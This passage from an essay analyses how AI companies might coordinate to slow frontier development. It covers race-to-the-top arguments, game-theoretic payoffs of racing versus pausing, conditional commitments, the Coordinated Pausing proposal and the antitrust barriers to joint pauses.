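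However, a company that pauses removes the risk from its own models. In the earlier example, three companies that each incur a 1% risk of catastrophe per month reach a total of 42% over 18 months. If one of them stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 30%, whether or not the company that stopped was the leader. But if the other two take over its staff and customers, become more reckless, and incur 1.5% a month each, the total returns to 42%.

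The condition also fails in close races, where *Racing to the Precipice* puts the greatest risk, because nobody would pause if every company adopted it. Even a clear leader could pause only briefly. If "significant" means two months, a company with a three-month lead could pause for one month before the condition stopped requiring it to. To calculate its lead, the company would also have to know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are, so it would probably be guessing.

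Amodei makes a more hopeful argument for going first, which he calls the "race to the top." A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to adopt it. Amodei tells recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

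Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and draws its rivals into both races. If he is right that even the best company's precautions are badly inadequate, the race to the top doesn't justify the race to superintelligence. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for staying ahead. He worries that job applicants may cite a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff.

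The events of 2026 support Amodei more on safety practices than on the pace of development. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised the same, though neither has granted everything it promised. But The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that both companies kept releasing advanced models despite their calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents. A leader's example spreads audits more readily than restraint, because a rival can copy an audit without falling behind but gains on the leader by ignoring its delay.

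Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company holds back a particular model when it finds a problem. This can prevent an accident with that model, and it requires no agreement between companies. But if the company is behind the leaders, its delay doesn't slow progress at the frontier. The company also has little reason to consider harm that would fall mostly on others.

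An American company that waits can't count on its own government to restrain its domestic rivals, or on China's government to restrain Chinese ones. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed a few days later never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That same month, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Amodei welcomed the channel, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

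### Promises that depend on rivals

Axios says the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. AI may be safer if they all slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to the others. In the table, each number is what an outcome is worth to one company, and p is the chance that racing alone ends in a disaster that destroys all the company's gains.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
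| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 × (1 − p) | 1 |

If p is 20%, racing against a slow rival is worth 4, which is more than the 3 from slowing down together. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. If p is 60%, racing against a slow rival is worth only 2, so a company prefers to slow down if it is confident that its rival will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it arises once p exceeds 40%. A credible promise from its rivals is therefore enough to get a company to slow down if it believes racing is very dangerous. If it thinks the danger is modest, it must also face a penalty for cheating.

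A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down if named others do the same. Anthropic made one in June 2026, according to Tech Trenches, which called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a fair objection to a pledge that depends on every rival, but the lead calculation suggests that a pledge could depend on fewer of them. In the three-company example, A needs a promise only from B for its own six-week delay to be fully effective, because C is ten weeks behind.

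However, B has its own reason to want C included. B starts six weeks ahead of C, so if A and B wait six weeks and C doesn't, C catches up with B. C may in turn demand that a fourth company be included, so the promise can grow to cover the whole industry even though the safety argument needs only two companies. A might prevent this by offering B something in return, such as a shorter delay. If A waited six weeks and B only two, both would arrive six weeks after A's original date, and the frontier would still move by six weeks.

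Repetition makes such promises easier to keep. AI Futures Project thinks that once all the companies trust the same risk assessments, they could de-escalate step by step, although any one of them could defect and restart the race. With p at 20%, secret racing earns a company an extra point a month until its rivals notice. After that everyone races, and the company loses two points a month compared with continued cooperation. A company that cheats for one month therefore loses more than it gains if the race lasts at least another month after discovery. But the threat of retaliation won't deter a company that expects to win before its rivals notice. The agreement is therefore weakest just before the most powerful AI arrives, when extra time is also worth most.

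### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the danger and met safety thresholds. The pause covers training and deploying the failed model and similar ones, and publishing related research. Developers also restrict access to similar models already on the market, though this is impossible for models with open weights.

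The trigger solves part of the competitive problem, because the company that finds a danger doesn't have to stop alone. But the paper doesn't specify which models count as "similar", and who gains depends on that. Suppose the leader pauses for 10 weeks after its model fails a test. If a follower 12 weeks behind has to pause as well, the lead stays at 12 weeks. If the follower's weaker models don't count as similar, it can keep training throughout the pause, and the lead falls to 2 weeks. A leader that expected this would have a reason not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities.

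The paper describes four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests, or be required to pause by law. The versions that rest on agreement face the antitrust problem, because American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint decision to hold back better products looks much like one. Good intentions are not enough to make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

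Voluntary pauses carry the least legal risk because each company decides for itself, but any company can choose to continue. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that a third party could tell the other companies about a failed test, which would avoid some of the legal concerns. A court might still infer an agreement if every company signed the same contract with the same auditor. A legal duty to pause is the clearest solution, because the companies would be obeying the state rather than making a deal with each other.

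Altman has taken different views of this obstacle. According to Inc. Russia, he said in a podcast last summer that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that didn't look like collusion between the leading companies or let them use regulation to shut out competitors. In September, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said companies do not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start giving the public confidence in their work. His examples were outside auditors and the safety cases that OpenAI now writes before major reinforcement-learning runs. A company can do both without consulting its rivals, but neither is a shared limit on capability, for which the legal problem remains.

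Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such limits in their essay of 30 November 2026. They praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they also argue that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and think every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

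This isn't yet an offer that a rival could accept. Constantin notes that the essay doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A usable offer, with invented figures, might read: "OpenAI will train no base model below a log-perplexity of 0.70 before 1 July 2027, provided that Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI make the same promise to a named auditor by 1 February. Any of them may withdraw 30 days after the auditor reports a breach." Anthropic could accept or reject an offer this specific, but antitrust law restricts this kind of agreement, so the companies would probably need a government's permission before signing. The offer also wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so its drafters would have to consider China's likely progress when setting the end date.
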